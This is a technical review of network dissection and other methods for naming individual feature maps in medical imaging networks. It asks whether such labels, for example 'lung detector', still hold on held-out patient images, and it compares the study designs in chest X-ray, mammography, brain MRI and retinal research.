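# Stability of feature-map concept detectors between training and held-out images in medical networks

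## How a feature map comes to be labelled a lung detector

A concept detector is a single channel in an image-recognition network whose strongest responses overlap something that people can name. In a network that reads chest X-rays, researchers may call a channel a lung detector because it responds mostly within the lungs. They base the name on measurements from a particular set of images. Label stability is how consistently a channel gets the same name when that set changes. In medicine, the most important change is from the training images to images of new patients. A radiologist who reads "lung detector" in a paper will probably expect the channel to respond mostly within the lungs on new X-rays too, but this has to be tested.

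### From X-ray to feature map

The medical networks in this report are convolutional neural networks, which process data arranged on a grid, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains their main operation for radiologists. The program places a small array of numbers, called a kernel and typically 3 × 3, over one patch of the image. It multiplies each number in the kernel by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum at the matching position of a new grid. It then moves the kernel one step and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The new grid is called a feature map. If the kernel's numbers match a vertical edge, the map has high values wherever the image has a vertical edge, so it records where the pattern appears and how strongly.

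A convolutional layer applies many kernels to the same input and produces a stack of feature maps, one per kernel. A simple function usually sets the negative values to zero. The next layer takes the whole stack as input, so later layers can respond to patterns more complicated than edges. Pooling layers between these layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the highest value in each 2 × 2 block. At the end, a fully connected layer turns the result into an output such as a probability for each disease.

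Nobody writes the kernels by hand. During training, the program compares its outputs with the correct answers for a batch of images, expresses the error as a single number, the loss $L$, and moves every adjustable number $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w := w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. The developers of a pneumonia classifier need not supply a lung outline during this process. If a feature map ends up following the lungs, that is a by-product of reducing diagnostic errors.

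A well-known chest X-ray classifier makes the scale concrete. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a 121-layer network that takes a frontal film, reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, and in its extended version returns a probability for each of 14 findings, among them pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. The design, DenseNet, came from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. It groups its layers into four blocks, and within a block each layer receives the feature maps of all the layers before it. The maps measure 56 × 56 in the first block, then 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7. Their number follows from simple bookkeeping. The network starts with 64 maps, each layer adds 32, and between blocks the network halves the total. With 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers in the four blocks, the totals at the end of each block are:

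- 64 + 6 × 32 = 256
- 128 + 12 × 32 = 512
- 256 + 24 × 32 = 1,024
- 512 + 16 × 32 = 1,024

The convolutional part therefore ends in 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of only 49 numbers. The network averages each map down to one number, and the final layer adds these averages up with weights. For finding $c$, the score before its conversion to a probability is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k$$

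where $\bar f_k$ is the average of map $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of that map for finding $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Cohen, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning*, took such a vector of 1,024 numbers from a chest X-ray DenseNet and tried to predict the severity of disease from it. Without the averaging, the weighted sum of the maps is a heatmap of the regions that counted towards a diagnosis, and Rajpurkar and colleagues published heatmaps of this kind.

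To label a feature map such as map 417, researchers have to show the network many images and look at where that map's values are high. The weights and heatmaps can't replace this step, because the weight $w_{c,k}$ gives only the influence of map $k$ on finding $c$, and the heatmap mixes all 1,024 maps. Researchers call the part of the network they label a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the word for any small part of a network that can have an independent meaning, and lists a single channel of a convolutional network among the simplest cases. In work on concept detectors, the unit is one feature map.

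### Network Dissection

The usual procedure for naming units is network dissection, introduced in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It treats each unit as if it were meant to outline objects and scores how well the unit outlines each concept on a long list, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method at greater length.

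Labelling a feature map requires images with concept masks, which record which pixels belong to which concept. For everyday photographs, Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into Broden, which has 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to kinds of scene. For chest X-rays, the concepts are organs, findings and equipment such as tubes. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) used 14 concepts, including parts of the lungs.

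**Activation threshold.** For each probe image $\mathbf{x}$, the researcher records the feature map $A_k(\mathbf{x})$ of unit $k$. All positions of all these maps together form one distribution of activations $a_k$. The threshold $T_k$ is the value that only the top 0.5% exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

With 1,000 probe images, a unit in the last block of the chest X-ray network yields 49,000 activations, and 245 of them exceed the threshold, an average of about one grid position for every four images. A single threshold covers the whole set, so one film may have a dozen positions above it and the next twenty films none, as expected of a unit that responds to something only some patients have. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally high activations exceeds it no more often than a unit with low ones.

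**Enlarging and binarising the map.** A 7 × 7 map does not line up with a mask that has the full resolution of the image. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it: each new pixel receives a weighted average of the nearest known values. One original position then corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so the outline of any organ is bound to be crude. The enlarged map $S_k(\mathbf{x})$ becomes a yes-or-no mask $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ of the pixels that fire:

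$$M_k(\mathbf{x}) = \big[\,S_k(\mathbf{x}) \geq T_k\,\big]$$

**Comparison with the concept masks.** Let $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ be the mask of concept $c$ in image $\mathbf{x}$. The score of unit $k$ for that concept is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

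The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. Summing before dividing gives one ratio for the whole collection. In the chest X-ray version, the sums include all images that contain the concept.

**Cutoff and choice of concept.** A unit counts as a detector of concept $c$ if its score exceeds 0.04. Many units pass for more than one concept, and the procedure keeps the concept with the highest score:

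$$\text{label}(k) = \arg\max_c \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} \quad \text{provided that} \quad \max_c \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} > 0.04$$

A unit that doesn't reach the cutoff for any concept gets no label. For the others, the published label is usually one word, and readers don't see the score, the second-best concept or that concept's score unless the researchers report them separately.

### A worked example

Suppose two probe images have lung masks. In image A, the lungs cover 25 pixels and the unit fires on 10, 8 of them inside the lungs. In image B, the lungs cover 30 pixels and the unit fires on 4, 1 of them inside the lungs. The union for each image is the lung pixels plus the firing pixels minus the shared ones, which would otherwise count twice.

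| | Lung pixels | Firing pixels | Shared | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 25 | 10 | 8 | 27 | 0.296 |
| Image B | 30 | 4 | 1 | 33 | 0.030 |
| Both, pooled | 55 | 14 | 9 | 60 | 0.150 |

The pooled IoU is 9/60 = 0.15, well above the cutoff, so the unit is labelled a lung detector if no other concept scores higher. The label is due almost entirely to image A, and the IoU on image B alone is 0.030, which is below the cutoff.

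The mean of the two separate values is 0.163. It differs slightly from the pooled ratio because the mean gives both images equal weight, while the pooled ratio gives more weight to the image with the larger union. Khakzar and colleagues call their score an average, although their formula is the pooled one. The difference is harmless here, but it can change a unit's label. Suppose one film has 4 lung pixels and the unit fires on 2 pixels, both inside the lung, while another film has 96 lung pixels and the unit does not fire at all. The mean of the separate values is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, while the pooled value is 2/100 = 0.02. The unit easily qualifies as a lung detector under the first rule but gets no label under the second. Anyone who compares labels from two studies has to know which rule each applied.

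The score also depends on which images are included in the sums. Zhou and colleagues sum over every image that has at least one label of the same category as the concept, such as "object" or "colour", whether or not the concept itself appears. Suppose the example also includes an image C that has a heart mask but no lung mask, and the unit fires on 6 of its pixels. If heart and lungs belong to one category, those 6 pixels enlarge the union and the score falls to 9/66 = 0.136. The chest X-ray rule excludes image C, so the score remains 0.15. This difference may be minor for lungs, since every chest film shows them and only the mask can be missing. It matters more for a finding such as pneumonia, because films without pneumonia never enter the sums, and firing on healthy lungs in those films does not lower a unit's score.

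### How much a label tells

A cutoff of 0.04 is low, because the shared area need only exceed one twenty-fifth of the combined area. The examples that Bau and colleagues display on their project page, presumably among the better ones, range from 0.058 for a train detector to 0.293 for another. Scores are low partly because a unit that fires on about 0.5% of pixels cannot cover a large organ, so the organ's size limits the IoU the unit can reach. Bau and colleagues report that their rankings of whole networks were the same at other cutoffs, but an individual unit with a score of 0.045 would lose its label at a cutoff of 0.05.

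Zhou and colleagues tested whether the labels match what people see. Paid raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, the raters accepted 71% of the procedure's labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the phrases that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The procedure's labels were accepted more often in the deeper layers, where object labels such as "lung" would belong, but the test used photographs of everyday scenes, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for radiographs.

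Some evidence also supports naming single units rather than arbitrary blends of them. The same researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last layer, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. A following layer can undo such a rotation, so the network loses no ability to classify. However, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A network's accuracy therefore does not guarantee that its units can be named.

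Many units get no label, and many others share one. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, in a 16-layer network trained on photographs of objects, 193 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched no concept and 91 were dog detectors. An unlabelled unit may still respond to something specific that has no masks in the probe set. Without lung masks, for example, the method cannot label any unit a lung detector, even if the network has learned to detect lungs. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set".

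In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) raised the share of firing pixels from 0.5% to 1%, replaced human-drawn masks with the output of a separate segmentation program, and scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. They kept the 4% cutoff. A unit in an unchanged network could get a different label under these settings than under the earlier ones.

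### Training, probe and held-out images

A label thus depends on the network's weights and on the probe images with their masks. Zhou and colleagues changed the weights by taking a network trained to recognise objects and continuing its training on scenes, and they applied the same Broden images before and after. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept, and one dog detector became a waterfall detector. When the training ran from scenes to objects, 135 units kept theirs. Label stability in medicine instead concerns fixed weights and new images. The unit is then unchanged, so any change of label comes from the images, their masks or the scoring rules.

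Three groups of images need separate names:

- Training images are those on which the developers fitted the network's weights.
- Probe images are those, with concept masks, on which researchers choose a unit's label. They may or may not be training images.
- Held-out images played no part in either step.

Yamashita and colleagues say developers customarily divide their images into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set, ideally used only once, at the end. Information about the validation set leaks into the model through those choices. CheXNet's developers, for example, kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images. A strict test of label stability would therefore leave validation images out of the held-out group.

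Medical images have to be divided into training and held-out sets by patient. CheXNet's training set for pneumonia held 98,637 images of 28,744 people, about 3.4 each. A random division of films would have put many people in both sets, and a second film of the same chest is hardly a new image. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a patient-disjoint split, in which the sets share no patients. Cohen and colleagues did the same with repeated films of their COVID-19 patients. Their study also shows that "training" has to be defined for each part of a model. They fitted the DenseNet on 88,079 films without COVID-19, froze it, and then fitted a small regression on top using about half of 94 COVID-19 films. That half were training images for the regression, but all 94 films were new to the feature maps.

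The word "held-out" causes similar confusion. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues computed IoU scores on what they call held-out validation images, which the network had not trained on. But they also used those images to choose each unit's label, which makes them probe images in the terms above. Picking the highest of 1,825 scores on one set of images favours a concept that happened to score high there, so the winning score is not an independent check on the label. The researchers were more careful when they ranked units by how much accuracy fell without them, making the ranking on training images and measuring the effect on validation images.

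The two distinctions, between images inside and outside the training set and between images inside and outside the probe set, combine into four cases.

| | In the probe set | Outside the probe set |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training set** | Both the weights and the label depend on these images | The weights depend on these images, the label does not |
| **Outside the training set** | The label depends on these images, the weights do not | Held-out images: neither depends on them |

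To test whether a label chosen on training images still fits new ones, a study has to label units using probe images from the training set and then score the same units on held-out images. The score may fall because the label was chosen to fit the probe images or because the network was trained on them. Scoring the units on training images outside the probe set helps separate these causes. Suppose a lung detector scores 0.15 on its probe images and 0.10 on other training images. The network was trained on both groups, so the drop comes from having chosen the label on the probe images. If the score then falls to 0.03 on held-out images of otherwise similar patients, the further drop suggests that the unit detects lungs better in images the network was trained on.

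The 2020 paper contains one small check on held-out images. Unit 150 of a scene-recognition network was labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0% on the validation images. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs that shares no images with the network's training set. A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated ImageNet's airplane classes from its other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The check covers only one unit, and it measures whether the unit responds to pictures that contain an airplane, not whether its firing pixels still overlap the airplane by more than 4%.

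## Which images medical studies used to label units

Researchers have labelled units in networks that read chest X-rays, mammograms, brain scans, eye photographs and cancer scans. One of the studies below clearly used the training images to label units. A few took some or all of their labels from images outside the training set. For the others, it is unclear whether the images came from the training set.

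### Labels from the training images

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) trained VGG-16, a 16-layer network, to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used 400 training films and 80 validation films from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and half of each set showed no disease. They labelled the 512 units of the last convolutional layer with body parts instead of diseases.

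The films came without outlines of body parts, so Ngan and colleagues trained a second network on films from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection to locate nine regions: the windpipe, the upper mediastinum (the space between the lungs above the heart), the outline of the heart, and the left and right collarbones, hila (where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs) and costophrenic angles (the lower outer corners of the lungs). They then ran this network on the CheXpert films and corrected missing or misplaced regions by hand.

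A unit scored a hit on a film if the IoU between its activated area and a region exceeded 0.5. Its label was the region it hit most often across the training set, provided it hit that region on more than 70% of the films (more than 280 of 400). A unit that often hit more than two regions got no label. About 19% of the 512 units (roughly 97) received a label.

This rule is much stricter than the usual one. If the union of the two masks had the same area on every film, a unit that only just passed would have a pooled IoU of at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with the usual cutoff of 0.04. The rule also prevents a unit from passing because of a single film, as the one in the worked example did. It checks that a unit behaves consistently across 400 films, but the network was trained on all of them. Frontal films also show the body in much the same position, so a unit that always fired at the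 same spot in the frame might pass as a heart detector.

Ngan and colleagues also used ablation to test whether the labelled units matter to the diagnosis. The network classified 96.2% of films correctly with all 512 units active, 94.3% with only the labelled 19% active, and 93.0% with only the unlabelled 81% active, so the unlabelled units also carry most of the information the network needs. With random sets of unlabelled units no larger than the labelled set, accuracy levelled off at about 78%. The units for the heart outline, the upper mediastinum and the two hila gave 92.0% accuracy on their own. Those for the collarbones and costophrenic angles gave 54.8%, little better than guessing, although fluid around the lungs typically shows in the lower lung zones.

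These accuracies also appear to come from the training films. An accuracy on the 80 validation films has to be a multiple of 1.25%, and neither 93.0% nor 92.0% is one. They correspond to exactly 372 and 368 correct answers on the 400 training films. If the accuracies were measured on the training films, both the labels and the evidence that the labelled units matter come from images used to train the network.

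The labels also affected which units went into a diagnostic model. Ngan and colleagues turned the network's units into a short decision tree, which at first used one unit for the upper mediastinum, one for the heart outline, two for the right collarbone and one without a label. An experienced medical professional could not connect the collarbone units or the unlabelled one with pleural effusion, so Ngan and colleagues replaced them with units for the left and right hilum. Sensitivity (the share of diseased films correctly identified) stayed at 93.0%, and specificity (the share of healthy films correctly identified) rose from 96.0% to 96.5%. A clinician who edits a model this way relies on "left hilum" still describing the unit in new patients' films.

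The validation films appear in the study only as four worked examples. Two are healthy and two show effusion, and the network classified one of each pair correctly. On the healthy film that it wrongly flagged, whiteness around the point where the windpipe divides had weakened the response of the upper-mediastinum unit. This helps explain the error but doesn't show whether the unit's activated area still overlapped the upper mediastinum by more than 0.5. The region-finding network could have outlined the regions in all 80 validation films, so scoring the labelled units on them would have taken little extra work.

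### Labels from images outside the training set

Labelling units on a different collection is a simple way to keep training images out of the probe set. Khakzar and colleagues did this for most of the networks in their 2021 study, which were all DenseNet-121s, the same design as CheXNet. They trained two networks to recognise chest diseases on CheXpert. Several others, first trained on CheXpert or ImageNet photographs, estimated COVID-19 severity on films from BrixIA, which includes severity scores. To label units, they used NIH films with boxes around eight diseases, and COVID-19 films with outlines of diseases, parts of the lungs and equipment. They kept the usual activation threshold and detection cutoff.

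One of the CheXpert networks had an ordinary loss and the other a weighted one. If $y_c$ is 1 when a film shows disease $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the network predicts, the weighted loss for a film is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \big[\,\beta_c\, y_c \log \hat y_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-\hat y_c)\,\big]$$

The weight $\beta_c$ is the number of films without the disease divided by the number with it in the current batch. If 4 films out of 100 show pneumonia, $\beta_c$ is 96/4 = 24, and missing a pneumonia adds 24 times as much to the loss as it would without the weight. This keeps rare diseases from having too little influence on training.

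Khakzar and colleagues counted 100 detectors with the weighted loss and 65 with the ordinary loss. The weighted loss tripled the number of detectors for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. It did not improve the network's diagnoses, as measured by AUC (how well the network ranks diseased films above healthy ones) or the F1 score (another summary of accuracy). Networks that diagnose about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many units receive a label.

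Such counts compare two networks on the same images and don't track individual units, so they can't measure label stability. Two sets of films could each yield 65 detectors with no units in common.

The severity networks had more detectors when they scored six lung regions separately than when they gave one score for the whole film. Pretraining on CheXpert also produced more detectors than pretraining on ImageNet. Khakzar and colleagues then labelled the units of two of these networks at several points during training. Detectors of consolidation and of ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch typical of COVID-19, increased in number, while left-lung detectors decreased. The weights changed while the probe images stayed the same, as in the retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

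In one analysis, Khakzar and colleagues applied unit labels to new images without checking the labels on those images. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the severity score for BrixIA films of severe COVID-19, using integrated gradients, which adds up the effect on the output as an activation grows from zero to its actual value. In the films they display, the top contributor was a unit labelled "consolidation", which is medically plausible and would be expected if the label still fitted. But the label came from the NIH and COVID-19 probe films, and BrixIA's severity scores don't include an outline of the consolidation to compare with the unit's activated area.

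In a second example, from mammography, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) used a public collection of 2,500 breast examinations, each with two images of each breast, for *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*. They split the data by patient into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets. They trained four networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) to decide whether a patch of a mammogram contained a malignant lesion. The AUC on the validation set ranged from 0.86 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing.

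Wu and colleagues had experts label units by eye instead of using concept masks. They passed the validation patches through each network, collected the patches that activated a unit most strongly and highlighted the activated area in each. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors of the study, viewed these images in an online survey, described what they saw and noted how it related to breast cancer. The researchers compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary of breast radiology. The names included "masses with spiculated edge", "calcifications, innumerable" and "pectoralis muscle". Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to a mixture, such as masses and calcifications.

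The labels come from images of patients outside the training set, unlike those in most of the other studies. But the method uses no IoU or detection cutoff, so there is no way to compute how well a name fits. A name also describes only the patches that activate a unit most strongly. The validation set has about 250 examinations, or 1,000 mammograms, and another 250 examinations would supply different top patches and perhaps a different name. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the three readers agreed, so different readers might label the same patches differently. The choice of units was not neutral either, because Wu and colleagues surveyed 40 to 50 units from a network's last layer and picked them partly because their top patches mostly contained cancer.

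It is also slightly unclear which part of the data Wu, Peck and colleagues displayed. In another version of the paper, with the same title, they refer to the validation split in one place and the test set in another. Both are outside the training set, so the main point stands, but in either case these are probe images, not held-out ones.

### Studies that leave the question open

In the 2021 chest X-ray study, Khakzar and colleagues trained a third group of networks to separate healthy from unhealthy films, using CheXpert, BrixIA and NIH films together. The disease boxes used for labelling also came from the NIH collection. They do not say whether they removed the films with boxes from the training data, so some probe images may have been training images. Their public code might show whether they removed these films.

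The network without a weighted loss had few detectors, mostly for an enlarged heart or for the heart and mediastinum as a whole. The weighted version also had many for consolidation, pneumonia and collapsed lung tissue. Both had fewer than the networks trained on named diseases. If some boxed films were used in training, that would probably have raised the counts, so it can't explain the lower counts. But nobody could then tell whether "pneumonia detector" describes these units on new films.

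Khakzar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features*, used NIH films both to train networks and to label their units. They compared four losses on a ResNet50 with 7 × 7 final maps and a DenseNet that they cut short to keep its maps at 28 × 28. Small findings such as nodules are hard to locate on the 7 × 7 grid.

Their rule differs from Network Dissection's. For each unit, they kept the top 1% of activations in the DenseNet and the top 4% in the ResNet50, and grouped neighbouring active positions into connected patches. Any patch that overlapped a disease box counted as a detected concept. They did not compute IoU or require a minimum overlap, so a large patch that merely touches a box counts as much as one that fills it. They counted the feature maps with at least one patch that overlapped a box and divided by the number of films. The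 table gives these averages for the networks that predicted each disease separately.

| Loss | Cut-down DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 141 | 328 |
| Weighted | 157 | 441 |
| Focal | 143 | 570 |
| Class-balanced focal | 163 | 390 |

The last two losses put extra weight on examples that are difficult for the network, and the class-balanced version also corrects for how rare each disease is. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that handling the imbalance consistently increases the number of concepts. That holds for the counts above. But in a second count, which includes repeated patches in the same map, the ResNet50 scored lower with the class-balanced focal loss (546) than with the ordinary loss (562).

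These figures are averages per film, and the researchers did not give any unit a lasting label. An average of 141 could mean that the same 141 maps respond on every film, or that a different 141 respond each time. The researchers had the per-film data needed to tell which, but published only the averages.

Khakzar and colleagues state that they used test images to compare the network's heatmaps with the disease boxes. They describe the probe images for the concept counts only as an "annotation subset". If both analyses used the same films, the counts come from outside the training set, but the wording does not establish that they did.

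The same uncertainty applies to *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* (Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi, 2020), which studied networks that outline tumours in brain scans. The study trained three designs on BraTS 2018, a public collection of brain MRI scans with tumour outlines. All three shrink the scan step by step, then enlarge it to produce a full-size outline. Only two have shortcut connections between layers. On 48 held-out scans, their Dice scores for the whole tumour were 0.830, 0.788 and 0.743. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled tumours divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 means a perfect match.

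To label units, Natekar and colleagues kept the top 1% of activations, because that share gave the best results both by eye and in Dice score for the concepts with outlines. They therefore tuned the threshold on the same outlines they used for scoring, which favours high scores. They also cleaned up each unit's mask before scoring it, removing isolated specks and keeping only the largest connected area inside the brain. A unit that fires on the tumour and on several distant spots could lose those spots and score as a clean tumour detector. Because the published mask is no longer the unit's raw output, this step changes what the unit appears to do, unlike the other scoring changes described so far.

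For tumour parts, they compared the cleaned masks with the outlines using IoU, but they do not give the value of the detection cutoff. They had no outlines for other tissue, so they judged by eye that one unit detected white and grey matter. The tumour labels are less surprising than a lung detector in a pneumonia classifier, because these networks were trained to outline tumour parts. The tissue label is more interesting because the networks were not trained to separate brain tissue, but no measurement supports it.

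Natekar and colleagues collected activations from "the entire dataset", which could mean the training scans, the 48 test scans or both. They nevertheless write that one unit "specifically detects the whole tumor region for any image in the input distribution". Their evidence for this claim of label stability is a set of overlays on individual scans with IoU scores. Reporting the unit's IoU separately for the training scans and the 48 test scans would have tested the claim directly.

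### Phrases and autoencoder features

More recently, some researchers have departed from the original method by naming units with phrases instead of masks, and others by naming something other than a single feature map.

Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, use Mammo-CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of mammograms and radiology reports to place matching images and texts close together. The procedure has three steps. First, Mammo-CLIP scores how well each probe image matches each of 763 phrases, of which 369 concern mammography. Second, the researchers record the average activation of each unit on every image. Third, they give the unit the phrase whose matches best fit the images that activate the unit most. The score for phrase $t_m$ and unit $k$ is

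$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, k) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(t_m \mid D_k)\big] - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

where $D_k$ is the set of images with the highest activations, usually 100, and $\lambda$ is set to 1. The second term penalises phrases that match almost every mammogram.

This method needs no hand-drawn masks, but it discards location. A unit that fires in a corner of every mammogram with an implant would still be labelled an implant unit. The main experiment is also somewhat circular because the network under study is the image half of the same Mammo-CLIP model that supplies the phrases, so any errors in the model may affect both sides of the comparison.

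The probe images came mainly from VinDr-Mammo, a public collection also used in training Mammo-CLIP. Salahuddin and colleagues specify its test set for some analyses but only the collection for others. Of the 763 phrases, 298 matched units in the mammography-trained network well enough to count as learned, with the layer's average similarity as the cutoff. The top five phrases for unit 242 in the last layer all contained "calcification", and the unit's top five images all showed calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the phrases. Of the other two, "secretory calcification" was not visible in the images, and "stable calcification" could not be confirmed because a single examination cannot show whether a calcification is stable.

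The researchers also labelled unit 451, using 84 mammograms from EMBED, a different collection, chosen so that half had implants. Four of the unit's top five phrases mentioned implants, and four of its top five images contained them. Mammo-CLIP did not train on EMBED, so this label comes from new images. But including so many implants makes "implant" an easy label to find, and the researchers do not report whether unit 451 got the same label on VinDr-Mammo.

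Sparse autoencoders, the second new approach, start from the observation that a single unit often responds to several things at once. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, applied them to cancer segmentation models built as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and describe each patch by a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$. The autoencoder rewrites this as a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ in which most entries are zero:

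$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

The researchers fit $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ so that a second step can recover $\mathbf{h}$ from $\mathbf{z}$, while a penalty keeps $\mathbf{z}$ sparse. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature, and its values over all patches form a grid, much like a feature map, that researchers can compare with masks.

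Ma and colleagues named a feature when its IoU with an outlined lesion or organ part reached 0.5, more than twelve times the usual cutoff. Two board-certified radiologists then reviewed a selection of the names and agreed with all of them. The radiologists saw only features that had passed the overlap test, so their agreement does not show how many good names the test missed or how well the names fit images not used in the test. The researchers say they measured overlap "across all datasets", which does not distinguish training images from others.

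They found that, on a collection of prostate scans, cases in which the model drew a poor outline had fewer active features, with weaker activations, than cases in which it succeeded, and the difference exceeded 1.8 standard deviations. In the example they display, two features for zones of the prostate are active in both a success and a failure, but the feature labelled "tumor" is strongly active in the success and almost inactive in the failure. A label that fits a feature on average may therefore not fit it on patients for whom the model fails. The comparison sorts scans by outline quality, so it does not directly compare training and held-out images, but if a model fails more often on new patients, the "tumor" feature should be inactive more often there.

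### What happens when the images change

None of the studies above labelled the same units twice, once on training images and once on held-out images, though other medical studies may have. Two of the studies come closest, because they change the images in other ways.

Salahuddin and colleagues repeated their labelling with other probe sets. In one version, they used 5,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet and replaced Mammo-CLIP with the general-purpose CLIP model as the source of phrases. The labels shifted markedly from mammography towards everyday objects, but because the images and the source of phrases changed together, it is unclear how much of the shift each caused. In a second version, they mixed ImageNet photographs into the mammograms and kept Mammo-CLIP, as in the main experiment, which makes the effect of the images easier to isolate. The network trained on mammograms still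 matched mainly clinical categories, although everyday ones also appeared in its deeper layers. For both versions, they report how many concepts a layer matched, but not whether unit 242 is still a calcification unit.

The other study, *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025), tests on new images, but it tests concept directions instead of single units. It covers diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that shows in photographs of the back of the eye. A concept direction is a weighted combination of all the activations in a layer. To find one, the researchers collect activations for images with and without a type of lesion and fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept direction is the one in which the classifier's score rises fastest.

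In one study, researchers made clean examples by cutting lesions out of annotated photographs in the FGADR collection and pasting them onto photographs of healthy eyes. For the comparison group, they pasted patches of healthy tissue in the same way, so that traces of pasting would not reveal which images contained lesions. They fitted each direction on 128 images and tested it on 64 others made from different source photographs. Accuracy on the test images was close to chance when each example used lesions from a single source image, much higher with five source images, and higher still with ten. The researchers stopped at ten because they were short of annotated images.

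Corbetta and colleagues also ran the test on two networks, one they had trained on FGADR itself and one they had trained on APTOS, a different collection of eye photographs. The accuracies were similar, and the researchers conclude that the concepts do not depend heavily on the training collection. This is the closest published counterpart to the comparison of training and held-out images, and its result is mildly encouraging, but it has clear limits. Each network has its own directions, so the test cannot show whether a direction keeps its name. Different source photographs may still come from the same patient. And a classifier that can combine all the activations of a layer has a much easier task than a single feature map that has to overlap a lesion.

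Even if a concept remains easy to find in a network's activations, the network may not diagnose images from other collections correctly. The plain version of the APTOS network had a balanced accuracy of 96.8% on APTOS but averaged 57.2% on five other collections of eye photographs, where guessing would give 50%. These accuracy tests used different images from the concept test, so the results do not conflict.

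The table sets the designs side by side. Its last column records whether the probe images were also training images of the network.

| Study | Network | Probe images and concepts | Threshold and label rule | Result | Probe images used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngan and colleagues | VGG-16, 512 units | 400 CheXpert films, nine body regions | IoU above 0.5 on over 70% of films | About 19% of units labelled | Yes |
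| Khakzar and colleagues, 2021, disease and severity networks | DenseNet-121 | NIH and COVID-19 films, 14 concepts | Top 0.5%, pooled IoU above 0.04 | 65 detectors, or 100 with weighted loss (CheXpert) | No |
| Khakzar and colleagues, 2021, healthy/unhealthy networks | DenseNet-121 | As above | As above | Few detectors without weighted loss, more with it | Unclear |
| Wu and colleagues | AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-152 | Validation mammograms, free descriptions | Three experts view top patches, no cutoff | 134 units compared with BI-RADS | No |
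| Natekar and colleagues | Three segmentation networks | Brain MRI, tumour parts and tissue | Top 1%, IoU with unstated cutoff, or by eye | Units for whole tumour, swelling and brain tissue | Unclear |
| Khakzar and colleagues, 2022 | Cut-down DenseNet, ResNet50 | NIH films with disease boxes | Top 1% or 4%, any overlap with a box | 141 to 171 maps per film (DenseNet), 278 to 570 (ResNet50) | Unclear |
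| Salahuddin and colleagues | EfficientNet-B5 | VinDr-Mammo and 84 EMBED images, 763 phrases | Most similar phrase | 298 phrases learned | Unclear for VinDr-Mammo, no for EMBED |
| Corbetta and colleagues | ResNet50, directions | Eye photographs with pasted lesions | Linear classifier, 128 images | Similar accuracy on 64 other images for both networks | No for the APTOS network, unclear for the FGADR network |
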